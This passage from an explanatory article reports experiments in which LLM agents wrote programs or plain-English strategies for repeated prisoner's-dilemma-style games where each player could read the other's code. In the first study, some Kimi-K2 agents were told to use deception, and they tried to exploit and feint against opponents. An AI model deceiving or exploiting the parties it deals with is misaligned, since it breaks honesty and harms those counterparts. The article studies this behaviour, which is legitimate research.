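The researchers then had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each program could read the other's code. After each match, the agents saw their opponents' programs and wrote new ones, for ten matches in all. The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

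The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The same was true in a coin-collecting game on a grid, where the agents could not copy well-known strategies such as tit for tat. This suggests that deception is hard to profit from when others can read the code. But it does not show that the agents did well, since two players can earn the same amount by both defecting.

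The experiment did not compare one-boxers with two-boxers either. The agents differed in their instructions, and even a CDT agent would have reason to submit a conditional cooperator. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies failed to cooperate.

Glass replaced programs with strategies written in plain English, which a language model interpreted. In each round, one player reads another's strategy, then either shares 60 units equally with that player or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. Each of the nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

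"Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest. It earned about 59.1 under Glass's scoring formula, compared with 48.1 for a strategy that always shares and 40.4 for one that always takes everything. When Mirror met itself, the model chose mutual sharing over mutual refusal. FairBot reaches the same result through Löb's theorem, whereas Mirror's result depends on how one model read the text.

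The payoffs also meant that players gave up little utility by cooperating conditionally. Glass used a logarithmic utility function, so a player's first 30 units are worth much more to her than the next 30. Receiving half the money in one round makes up for giving half away in about five others. The strategies were fixed documents, so Mirror's success is not evidence about which decision theory Claude prefers.
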